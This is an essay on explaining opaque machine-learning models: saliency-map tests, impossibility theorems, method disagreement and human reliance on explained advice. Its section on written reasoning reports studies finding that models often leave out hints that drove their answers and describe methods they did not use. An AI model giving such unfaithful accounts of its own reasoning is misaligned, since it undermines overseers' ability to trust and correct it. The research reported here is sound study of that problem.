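
The maps found the tag fairly well when the network used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't. Guided Backpropagation found the tag best but also gave the worst false alarms. All four methods had difficulty with the blurred background.

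The last column covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal the shortcut in this situation. By their own scale, three of the four scores are weak, so the two networks' maps did look different. But a hospital has only one network, with no version trained without the shortcut to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

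*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. It also evaluates explanations by comparing networks that have the shortcut with networks that don't, so a hospital couldn't learn how to read a single map from a good score alone.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how far an output depends on a concept the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied those concepts, missed the blur, and was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. In a study with 200 people, participants rejected a network with a shortcut only if they used TCAV and the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The work covers only images and doesn't include LIME or SHAP.

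### Tests without a known answer

Adebayo and others had proposed a simpler test in 2018, which compares the maps for a trained network with those for a network of the same design with random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so a faithful method should produce clearly different maps for the two. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) reports that for most kinds of heat map, the two networks' maps were strikingly similar. In the original study, plain gradients passed but Guided Backpropagation failed. This failure may explain its scores in the table, since a method that traces any sharp edge will find a tag whether or not the network uses it.

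Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a method could give different maps for trained and random networks and still be wrong about what the trained network uses.

Another approach is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's performance drops. If testers simply erase these features, performance may drop because the images are damaged. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed "Remove and Retrain", which retrains the model on the altered data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that this method requires access to the model that people often don't have.

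The M example suggests a worse problem, which is that retraining can make a correct explanation look wrong. Suppose a tool correctly reports that M uses the marker, and the testers erase all the markers and retrain. The new network may learn to use the lungs and still get 90%. The testers would conclude that the marker hadn't mattered, although M used nothing else. Retraining tests whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, not whether the original model relied on it.

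### What a fallible tool is worth

A tool can be useful without always being right. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that the classifier it has deployed is M and a 70% chance that it is L. It has a tool that flags the marker in 80% of cases if the model uses it and in 20% of cases if it doesn't. After a flag, the chance that the classifier is M is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

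If the tool doesn't flag the marker, the chance is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10%. At the second hospital, where M is right 50% of the time and L 90%, the expected accuracy changes accordingly:

| Result from the tool | Chance that the model is M | Expected accuracy at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet run | 30% | 78% |
| Flag | 63% | 65% |
| No flag | 10% | 86% |

The classifier hasn't changed, and its accuracy is still either 50% or 90%, but the hospital should now assign different probabilities to those two values.

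A flag is informative only because it is four times as likely for M as for L. If the tool flagged the marker 80% of the time for both, a flag would leave the chance of M at 30% and the expected accuracy at 78%, however convincing the heat maps looked. A test of the tool therefore has to include models like M and also models like L, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their normal networks.

Testers also have to estimate the rates of 80% and 20%. If they measured each on 50 networks, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 19 points either way. Within those margins, a flag could raise the chance of M from 30% to as little as about 40% or as much as about 98%.

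Once the tool has flagged the marker, the hospital can erase it from a few marked images and see whether the classifier changes its answers, which is much better than relying on these rates.

### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular tools can be as uninformative as the tool that flags equally often either way. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

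Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of how a model responds to small changes in a feature, for instance whether it responds at all. The sensitivity of her rule is the chance that it detects a response when there is one, and its specificity is the chance that it reports none when there is none. Both figures are for the worst case over all the models that fit each description. The theorem then says

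specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss exactly reaches this limit. The tool in the hospital example easily exceeds it, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% each.

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof depends on the baseline. They fix how a model behaves near the input, then change its behavior far away until the feature gets whatever score they choose. They can do this for two models that behave in opposite ways near the input, so both get the same score. The "either" and "both" models are a simple example of this problem. The proof requires that some of the baseline lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the family of models be rich enough to contain the altered functions, as ordinary neural networks are.

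The theorem concerns the worst case, which real training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and tried to infer from the scores whether the output was sensitive to a feature and whether raising the feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and two gradient methods could do better on tabular data, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing.

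The image result is less damaging than it sounds because each "feature" was a single pixel. A radiologist wants to know about a marker made of hundreds of pixels, and a method could fail on single pixels but still be useful for the marker. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiment doesn't show how often the failure occurs for them.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. This works well for a question like "does the answer change if I erase the marker?" It helps less when someone has no question yet, and many people turn to these tools because they don't have one.

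*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking decides the order of every pair of features, which is different from Bilodeau and colleagues' meaning. Suppose two training runs on the first hospital's images produce M and L. A faithful ranking puts the marker first for M and the lungs first for L, so it changes from one run to the next. A stable ranking gives the same order for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. A ranking that treats the two features as equal leaves their order undecided, so it isn't complete.

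The proof is only four lines long and a computer has checked it, so the logic is very secure. How much the result matters depends on what the ranking is for. A hospital that has bought one trained model should want the explanation to change if the developer retrains it and gets M instead of L. The loss of stability is a problem mainly for people who want to draw a general lesson from the data, such as which feature best predicts pneumonia.

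### Agreement between methods

Explanation methods are fallible, so an obvious precaution is to use several and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations. Twenty-two said they almost always compared several methods, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. They used several measures, such as the share of top-ranked features that two explanations had in common. On short news texts, most pairs of methods agreed on the exact position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On records of criminal defendants, the methods shared more of their top five features, but these records had only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. Even on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the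 features in roughly opposite orders.

The results for images depended on whether the methods scored patches or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they often measure different things. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present and 0 otherwise, then when both are present, erasing just one doesn't change the output. A method based on single erasures therefore gives both features a score of 0, while Shapley values give each 0.5. Both sets of scores are correct for what they measure, but a user who reads both as "importance" will see a conflict.

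Agreement is also hard to interpret. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on the defendants' records, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed. This pattern reflects how the methods work, so agreement within a pair is little evidence about the model. LIME and SHAP are also related. Lundberg and Lee showed that both describe a model's output as a sum of separate contributions, and that LIME produces Shapley values with a different weighting of the altered inputs it uses. If such a sum can't describe a model well, both may mislead in the same way.

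The hospital can calculate how much a second tool would help. Suppose it has two tools, each with the rates of 80% and 20%, and both flag the marker. If their errors are independent, both will flag M 64% of the time and L only 4% of the time, and the chance that the classifier is M rises to 87%. If they instead share most of their false alarms, perhaps because both react to any sharp edge, they might both flag L 16% of the time while still both flagging M 64% of the time. A double flag is then four times as likely for M as for L, the same ratio as for a single flag, so the second tool adds no information and the chance stays at 63%.

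Schuster and Boge propose conditions meant to guard against uninformative agreement between explanation methods. Different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same model or prediction, but different explanations when the models or predictions are clearly different. Before the methods are compared, each should pass a similar test on its own by explaining similar cases similarly and different cases differently. The demand for different explanations is the more valuable part, because without it a tool that highlighted the lungs in every X-ray would pass.

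It is hard to decide which models are similar. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing outputs will usually be enough, though they allow that one may sometimes have to look at a network's design too. Suppose that at some hospital the marker was present exactly when the disease was, and that L made no mistakes there. M and L would then give the same output for every patient. If similarity were judged by outputs alone, a method would have to explain the two models alike, and it would fail the test if it correctly reported that M used the marker and L used the lungs.

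They hold that consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy, because nobody knows the true explanation to compare them with. This overlooks tests with planted shortcuts, where the testers do know the true explanation, and direct experiments such as erasing the marker. They do accept that consistent explanations can all be wrong, and that nobody has yet measured how strongly meeting their conditions correlates with being correct.

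Developers can also make explanation methods agree on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models that increases this agreement and lets the developer control how much. The resulting model may be simpler, which would justify the agreement, or it may only have learned to behave in a way that these particular methods explain similarly. A buyer should therefore test it with an explanation method that was not used in training.

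### Internal mechanisms

These methods, all in use by 2017, mostly relate inputs to outputs. Newer work tries to identify the steps in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced parts of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku with components that are easier to interpret, and traced how these influenced one another. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step that seemed to represent Texas. To test this, they replaced the Texas pattern with the corresponding one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

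This is much better evidence than a plausible diagram, because the explanation predicted the result of an experiment that could have gone otherwise. But the researchers say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a person who sees only the successes could easily overrate the method. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* notes that an account of a network's circuits is still derived from the model by a method, so it needs testing just as a heat map does.

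### Reasoning that a model writes out

The same researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it got 95, its answer described carrying the one, which is a correct method taught in school but not the one the model had used.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which might be more faithful than an explanation given afterwards. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how faithful this reasoning is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of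 the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

Given these figures, written reasoning is much more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of using a hint, mentions 25% of the hints it uses, and never claims to have used one it ignored. If its reasoning mentions the hint, the model certainly used it. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the model used it falls only from 30% to 24%.

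Both models are several generations old by late 2026, and current ones may do better or worse, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to them without a new test. Written reasoning is still useful for detecting that something is wrong. In OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, it helped show that GPT-5.2 remembered a benchmark problem from its training. But reasoning that shows no sign of such memorization is weak evidence that none occurred.

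### The regress worry

If a hospital needs an explanation tool to show that its classifier is reliable, it also needs evidence that the tool is reliable. Grote and colleagues call this "epistemically pernicious territory", because the tool is often another model that may be unreliable too. Durán and Jongsma similarly argued that a heat map only replaces one opaque algorithm with another.

People can judge an explanation tool by its results, as they judge a classifier, so they don't need an endless series of further explanations of how each tool works. A hospital that has run its tool on many networks, some with planted shortcuts and some without, can know the tool's hit and false alarm rates without understanding how it works.

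Sometimes the hospital should just test the classifier and skip the explanation tool. But it may not yet have images from the scanners it will install next year, and it can plant shortcuts to test the tool at any time.

Grote and colleagues report that the philosopher David Watson applies Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing to explanations. On this idea, a claim gains support from passing a test only if it would probably have failed the test had it been false. The claim that M uses the marker passes a severe test if M's answers change when someone erases the marker, because they would very probably have stayed the same if M did not use it. The swap of Texas for California is impressive because it is also a severe test. A radiologist's remark that a heat map looks sensible hardly tests the claim, since maps often look sensible for models that use something else.

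Will Fleisher regards explanations as idealizations of the models they describe, much as a physicist's frictionless plane idealizes a real slope. An idealization is deliberately false in some respects, so it's no objection to LIME that a sum of ten patches leaves out most of what a network does. Explanations still seem to need testing on this view, because an idealization can fail, and Grote and colleagues remark that Fleisher doesn't say how to tell whether one has succeeded.

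One way to tell whether an explanation's omissions matter is to ask what the user will do with it. Physicists can ignore friction when it would hardly change their answer, but not when they want to know whether a parked car will roll away. Likewise, a hospital can ignore thousands of small influences on a classifier's output as long as the explanation gets the marker's influence right. The Shapley values for the "either" and "both" models can be used to share out credit, but not to predict what will happen without the marker. So explanations still need testing on Fleisher's view, though the view helps decide what to test.

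The part of the regress that remains is the familiar problem of whether test results apply to a new case. A tool's rates of 80% and 20% were measured on particular networks and shortcuts, and the shortcut in a hospital's own classifier may be of another kind. A tool that finds a tag may miss a blurred background, and a hospital that doesn't know which shortcut its classifier uses can't tell which of the two it resembles. The hospital has to judge whether the planted shortcuts are enough like the real one, just as it has to judge whether the first hospital's patients are enough like its own.

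## Whether a reliable, well-explained model explains the world

A doctor could learn everything about how M works from one sentence and still learn nothing about pneumonia. Understanding a model is therefore different from understanding the phenomenon it predicts, and scientists often want the second. A biologist who trains a network to recognize diseased tissue may care less about its answers than about what the disease does to the tissue, and may hope to learn this from an explanation of the network. Even if the network is reliable and the explanation has passed every test of faithfulness, she still needs a reason to think that what is true of the network is also true of the disease.

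### Possible and actual causes

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can use a model to understand a phenomenon without fully understanding the model. In her view, the main obstacle is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

In 1971, Thomas Schelling used a model simple enough to run by hand to study why so many neighborhoods are racially segregated. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbors are of the other kind, it is moved to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin can stay where it is when only 30% of its neighbors are of its own kind.

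This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild individual preferences could cause segregation without any racist institutions. A how-actually explanation identifies what does cause it in real cities. The checkerboard couldn't provide one, since institutions might have caused all of the segregation there. In the early 1990s, W. A. V. Clark tested the model against evidence about where people prefer to live and found limited support for it.

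Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Clark reduced this uncertainty without discovering anything new about the checkerboard. The explanation also stays the same whether someone uses coins or a computer, and whichever coin moves first. Sullivan makes the same point about a climate model that computes factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. One program multiplies as it goes, while another sets out the whole chain of multiplications before doing any of them. A climate scientist doesn't need to know which program the model uses.

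Sullivan accepts that people who knew only a model's inputs and outputs would learn little from it. But she thinks the developers of a neural network know more than this, because they know how they trained it and can use saliency maps to see roughly what it relies on.

### Three equally opaque networks

To show that link uncertainty is what matters, Sullivan compares three networks that she regards as equally opaque. One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. The network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which most of its training photographs showed.

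The second network, Deep Patient, uses medical records to predict 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained it on more than 700,000 patients and reported a 15% improvement in predictive accuracy. But it was poor at predicting diabetes without complications, which they had expected to be easy. They suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having been tested doesn't distinguish people who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Those decisions don't cause diabetes, so the network can't yet explain why people get it.

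Link uncertainty is highest for the third network, which Wang and Kosinski trained to recognize sexual orientation from photos on dating websites. Given five photos each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time, and its accuracy for women was 83%. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, because the theory predicts that gay and straight people differ in facial features. Yet they admitted that the network used many cultural features, such as grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth.

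The comparison gives good reason to think the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque. Testing the effect of opacity would require comparing networks that differ in it.

### Reasons to give opacity more weight

Sullivan's conclusion is controversial. Grote and colleagues also cite Boge on what understanding these models can provide, and they mention Räz and Beisbart in connection with the view that people need to interpret a model to assess its epistemic success. There is a good case for giving opacity more weight than Sullivan does.

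The factorial example is one weak point. A climate scientist can ignore how a program computes factorials because she knows what a factorial is and can check the results. Nobody has a similarly short description of what an image classifier computes. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels, far too many for anyone to list the right label for each.

It is also hard to reduce link uncertainty without reducing opacity. To find out whether Deep Patient's success depends on doctors' decisions, someone has to know which parts of the records it uses. The developers got a clue from its poor results on diabetes, but they could have learned more by seeing what it relied on. Sullivan partly allows for this when she writes that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, while the inner details of how it works do not. People then need at least enough transparency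 to identify those features.

Schelling's model also differs from a network in that its parts have clear meanings. Each coin stands for a person and each empty square for a vacant house, so Clark knew what to look for in real cities. Developers decide what a network's inputs and outputs stand for, but training sets the millions of numbers in between without giving them any meaning. This could be a serious problem when a network finds something new. Suppose a network sorted patients into a group that no doctor had named, and the group's members later turned out to respond to the same drug. The doctors would have discovered something real, but they might have no concept for what the patients had in common.

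Finally, it isn't clear that Deep Patient gives even a how-possibly explanation of disease. It shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, whereas Schelling's checkerboard shows how segregation could come about. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also concludes that Sullivan overstates the role of machine learning models in explanation. Jensen thinks the real obstacle is "mechanism uncertainty", or not knowing what causal process lies behind a relationship that the model has found. On this view, such models are phenomenological, meaning that they describe a regularity without giving its cause. A tide table compiled from past records is one example, because people can use it to predict high water without knowing that the moon is involved.

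In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan gives opacity a larger role, holding that a greater risk from error calls for more transparency as well as stronger outside evidence.

### What reliability and faithfulness leave out

If opacity were the whole problem, a perfect explanation of a perfect model would solve it. Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue that it would not, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They describe the usual practice as a chain:

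f ← h ← g

Here f is the function that nature follows, h is the trained model and g is the explanation. Each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates. People check reliability by comparing h's outputs with actual outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing g with h. Neither check compares anything with what Oh and Jin call the structure of the phenomenon, meaning its causes and mechanisms, so better scores on both can't show that the model works as the phenomenon does.

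They support this with three cases, in each of which the model agrees with the phenomenon over a wider range than in the one before. The first is DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks, which did much worse on images from another source. The saliency maps showed the side markers in the same way as the lungs. People had to know where the images came from and what the disease does to recognize that the markers were irrelevant.

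In the second case, an irrelevant feature accompanies the disease in every population that anyone can test. A possible example, from Oh and Jin, is the patient's position in DeGrave and colleagues' images. If one model uses signs of disease, another uses position, and both features always match the diagnosis, the models make the same predictions and get the same test results. Adding another population doesn't help. If position doesn't always match disease there, this is the first case again, and if it does, the results still can't distinguish the models.

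A single patient who was ill but positioned like a healthy person would settle the matter, but no such patient appears. Oh and Jin suggest two ways to get one. Researchers can add signs of the disease to an image while keeping the position fixed, or look for a ward that positions all its patients alike. Such a ward would be another population, so finding one would turn the second case into the first. Both methods require knowledge of the disease or of hospital routines. A faithful explanation would reveal that one model uses position, which testing could not, but it wouldn't show that position is irrelevant.

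### Two programs that are always right

In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no irrelevant features. Even then, an explanation of the model need not explain the phenomenon, as a simple example shows.

Imagine a machine with a knob and a dial. When someone sets the knob to n, the machine drops one ball into a tray, then two, then three, and so on up to n, and the dial shows how many balls are in the tray. A scientist can see the knob and the final reading but not the tray. She has two programs that predict the reading. Program A adds the numbers from 1 to n in turn. Program B uses the formula

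1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

The formula is correct because writing the numbers forwards, and then backwards underneath, gives n pairs that each add to n + 1. The pairs total n(n + 1), which is twice the sum.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Values it computes when n = 4 | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 5, 20, 10 |
| Correct predictions | 100% | 100% |
| Faithful explanation | "Adds the next number to a running total" | "Multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result" |
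| Works like the machine | Yes | No |

The scientist can confirm everything in the table except the last row. If she has program A and concludes that the machine keeps a running total, she is right, but if she has program B and concludes that it multiplies and halves, she is wrong, although her evidence is just as good. Program B would work like a different machine, one that builds two staircases of blocks, fits them into a rectangle of n by n + 1, counts the blocks and halves the number. Neither program would work like a machine that looks up each answer in a stored list. Oh and Jin conclude that a scientist who gets the structure right in this way has been lucky and doesn't know it.

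Good evidence often doesn't guarantee the truth of what it supports, but it at least raises the probability, as an output of "pneumonia" from L raises the probability that the patient is ill. The scientist's evidence doesn't favor one mechanism over another in this way, because both programs predict perfectly whichever machine is behind the dial. Even if a training method had produced her program, it would have used only settings and final readings, which are the same for all three machines. So if she thought there was a 30% chance of a running total before she looked inside her program, she should still think so afterwards.

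She does learn something about the mechanism from the readings. She can rule out a machine that squares n, for example, because its dial would show 16 when n is 4. But she could have learned this from the readings without either program.

She has to interfere with the machine to choose among the remaining mechanisms. If she sets the knob to 4 and stops the machine after the third drop, the dial shows 6, which is an intermediate value of program A but not of program B.

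### Building the structure in

Developers can try to get around the argument by restricting the models they consider. If the scientist allowed only programs that keep a running total, a faithful explanation of the program she found would describe a running total, which would be correct for the first machine. Oh and Jin accept this, but point out that she would have put the structure in herself. The assumption may be good, but it needs evidence other than the program's predictions and its explanation.

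They add that such a restriction makes the program match the machine only down to a certain level of detail. Program A and the machine both keep a running total, but the program adds binary digits in a chip while the machine drops balls into a tray. To make them match at that level too, the scientist would have to specify how each addition takes place, which would leave nothing to discover from the program.

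Restrictions such as cropping X-rays to the lungs are still useful in practice, but they require people to know beforehand which features are irrelevant.

### Hypotheses worth testing

None of this is a reason to avoid using a reliable model for prediction, as Oh and Jin agree. The scientist can rely on program B for every reading of the dial.

An explained model can also suggest hypotheses, but Oh and Jin say that even this requires something from outside the model. A feature becomes a serious candidate only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or can be tested against the phenomenon. The last condition rules out little. For example, a hospital could test whether printing markers on X-rays gives people pneumonia, though nobody would think that hypothesis worth testing.

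How much understanding an untested hypothesis provides depends partly on what counts as understanding. Oh and Jin report that Räz and Beisbart connect how-possibly explanations with objectual understanding, which is a grasp of how things in a domain are related, even if only probabilistically. Deep Patient could plausibly give doctors some of this understanding. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) asks under what conditions a network also gives people explanatory understanding, which is an understanding of why something happens.

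Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, attributes a kind of understanding to the networks themselves. On this account, a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the target and supports reliable prediction. By this standard, program B might well understand the ball machine, even though it works quite differently. Freeborn grants that networks generally fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because their understanding is "symbolically misaligned with the target system".

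To establish a mechanism, researchers have to do for a network's hypothesis what Clark did for Schelling's. One of Oh and Jin's examples is a 2026 paper by Klein and colleagues, who used explainable AI to identify traits of type 2 diabetes in sections of human pancreas. In general, a trait that distinguishes diseased from healthy tissue might be a cause of the disease, an effect of it, an effect of the drugs patients take, or a result of how hospitals collected the samples. A network could use any of these to classify the tissue correctly, and a faithful explanation would highlight the trait in each case.

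Researchers could separate these possibilities with evidence that doesn't come from the network. If the trait also appeared in patients who had never taken diabetes drugs, the drugs couldn't be the whole explanation. If it appeared in samples that other hospitals had collected differently, the collection method would be a less likely source. The best evidence that the trait causes diabetes would come from producing it in healthy living tissue and finding that the tissue then released too little insulin. If the tissue kept working normally, the trait would probably not cause diabetes on its own, though doctors might still use it to recognize the disease.

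## Relying on a model's output when making decisions

A doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know what to do with a classifier's answers, but she doesn't need it to explain pneumonia. She can accept the answers, reject them, or combine them with what she has seen of the patient. The process that produces her final belief includes her own judgment, so it can be much more or much less reliable than the classifier.

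Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80% of patients, L is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 patients, we would expect:

| | L right | L wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

The doctor and L disagree about 260 patients. If she changes her mind only when L disagrees with her, her final accuracy depends on how she handles those 260. If she always sides with L, she is correct for 900 patients. If she tosses a coin, she is correct for 850 on average. She would be correct for 980 if she picked the right side every time, and for 720 if she picked the wrong side every time.

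To do better than L alone, she must reject its answers selectively. If she rejects 36 of the 180 answers that would have corrected her, she must reject more than 36 of the 80 that would have misled her.

### When a doctor and a model disagree

Hatherley discusses the reconciliation problem, which Krishnan also raised. It arises when, for example, a specialist recommends one treatment and a network recommends another. If a colleague disagreed with her, the specialist could ask for his reasons and might find that he had overlooked a test result. She can't question the network in this way. In what philosophers call a peer disagreement, two parties with the same evidence and similar expertise reach different conclusions, and it isn't obvious how far either should move toward the other's view.

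Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, the model or the human expert. Hatherley objects that people often can't tell which one that is. Some studies have claimed that models beat experts at certain tasks, but critics have typically found these claims exaggerated or misleading. Which one is more reliable can also depend on which patients are counted.

A doctor shouldn't always defer to L, even if she knows that it is more reliable overall. Suppose she is right about 95% of the patients whose diagnosis she feels sure of, and L is right about 90% of them. Out of 1,000 such patients, L alone is right in 45 cases and she alone is right in 95. She is therefore right in 68% of their disagreements about these patients, although L is right in 69% of their disagreements overall. The advice to defer to the more reliable party works only if it means the more reliable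 party on similar cases, and to apply it a doctor needs a record of her own accuracy, which few doctors have.

### Updates that change a model's mistakes

A doctor who works with a model for long enough may learn where it tends to go wrong, but an update can make that knowledge obsolete. Developers retrain models to keep up with changes in patients and equipment, and Hatherley points out that even a small change to the training data can greatly alter the resulting model. A doctor might enter the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. She might also get different diagnoses at two hospitals that retrain their copies of a model on data from their own patients.

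Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts can't explain why a model's current version gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input. The newer output isn't always better, but a tired doctor may assume that it is.

Suppose a developer retrains L and, without noticing, produces M. At the first hospital the test score stays at 900 out of 1,000, but the answers change on 180 images. If the doctor had learned to catch half of L's 100 errors, together she and L were right for 950 patients. M repeats only 10 of L's errors, so what she learned helps her catch about 5 of M's 100, and together she and M are right for only about 905 patients.

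Something like this happens in practice. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues from 2019, which found that the joint performance of people and models dropped sharply after updates and recovered only as people learned the new version's habits. Bansal and colleagues also defined a compatibility score for updates:

compatibility = the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right

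For the change from L to M, this is 810 out of 900, or 90%. The hospital can tell from this score that its doctors will have to relearn something, but not whether the change is an improvement, since replacing M with L would also score 90%.

Ordinary explanation tools don't solve the problem, because they explain one version at a time. Hatherley considers explanations that compare two versions, and "update cards" that list what has changed. He worries that the comparisons would be only approximate and that both remedies would give busy doctors more to read. These worries are fair for frequent small updates, but a doctor would surely want to be told that the new version relies on the marker.

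Human experts also change their minds without telling anyone, and Hatherley accepts that this causes trouble too. He replies that experts can answer questions about the change, and that a change in a model can affect far more decisions.

### Whether explanations help people use a model

An explanation of each output might help the doctor decide when to reject it. Researchers have run many experiments on this, usually by giving people a model's advice with or without explanations and counting their correct answers. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, report the difference as Hedges' g:

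g = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much participants' scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.09 is a gain of about 0.9 points.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks. People who got advice with explanations did clearly better than people who got no help, but only slightly better than people who got the advice alone.

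| Advice with explanations, compared with | Participants | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice alone, only studies with a low risk of bias | part of the above | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

So most of the benefit comes from the advice. The studies with the highest risk of bias reported the largest gain from explanations, 0.28, which suggests that even 0.09 is an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

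In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analyzed 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had collected in 2024. They used a harder standard, comparing people who worked with a model against whichever did better alone, the people or the model. On average, the combination did worse. When people had explanations but never learned the correct answers, the effect size g was −0.31 (negative values mean the combination did worse), with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of −0.48 to −0.11. When they had explanations and also learned the correct answer after each case, g was 0.3, but the interval, −0.18 to 0.48, included zero.

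The −0.31 comes from a comparison with the better party alone, not with the same advice unexplained, so it doesn't mean that explanations made people worse. It is compatible with Haag's small gain. The difference between studies with and without feedback is suggestive, since people who see the correct answers can learn which explanations go with mistakes. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it to some participants and not others, so something else about those 10 studies may explain the result. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

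Hospitals may find it hard to supply this kind of feedback. A doctor who sends a patient home often won't hear whether the patient got worse, or may hear only weeks later. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

### More trust and better-placed trust

Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. If its explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow any answer, they gain four correct answers and lose one. Their accuracy rises by three points, though they are no better at spotting errors. At the second hospital, where M is right half the time, the same increase would cause as many mistakes as it prevented.

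Researchers therefore have to count responses to right and wrong advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did so for explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations help people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. Overall "appropriate reliance" rose by 2.1 and 3.8 points in its two comparisons, so a researcher who looked only at that measure could easily have drawn a more favorable conclusion.

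Some explanations can worsen people's reliance on a model. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that list important features, show similar examples, or do both. None improved people's reliance compared with giving the model's advice alone. People relied more on incorrect advice when explanations included examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

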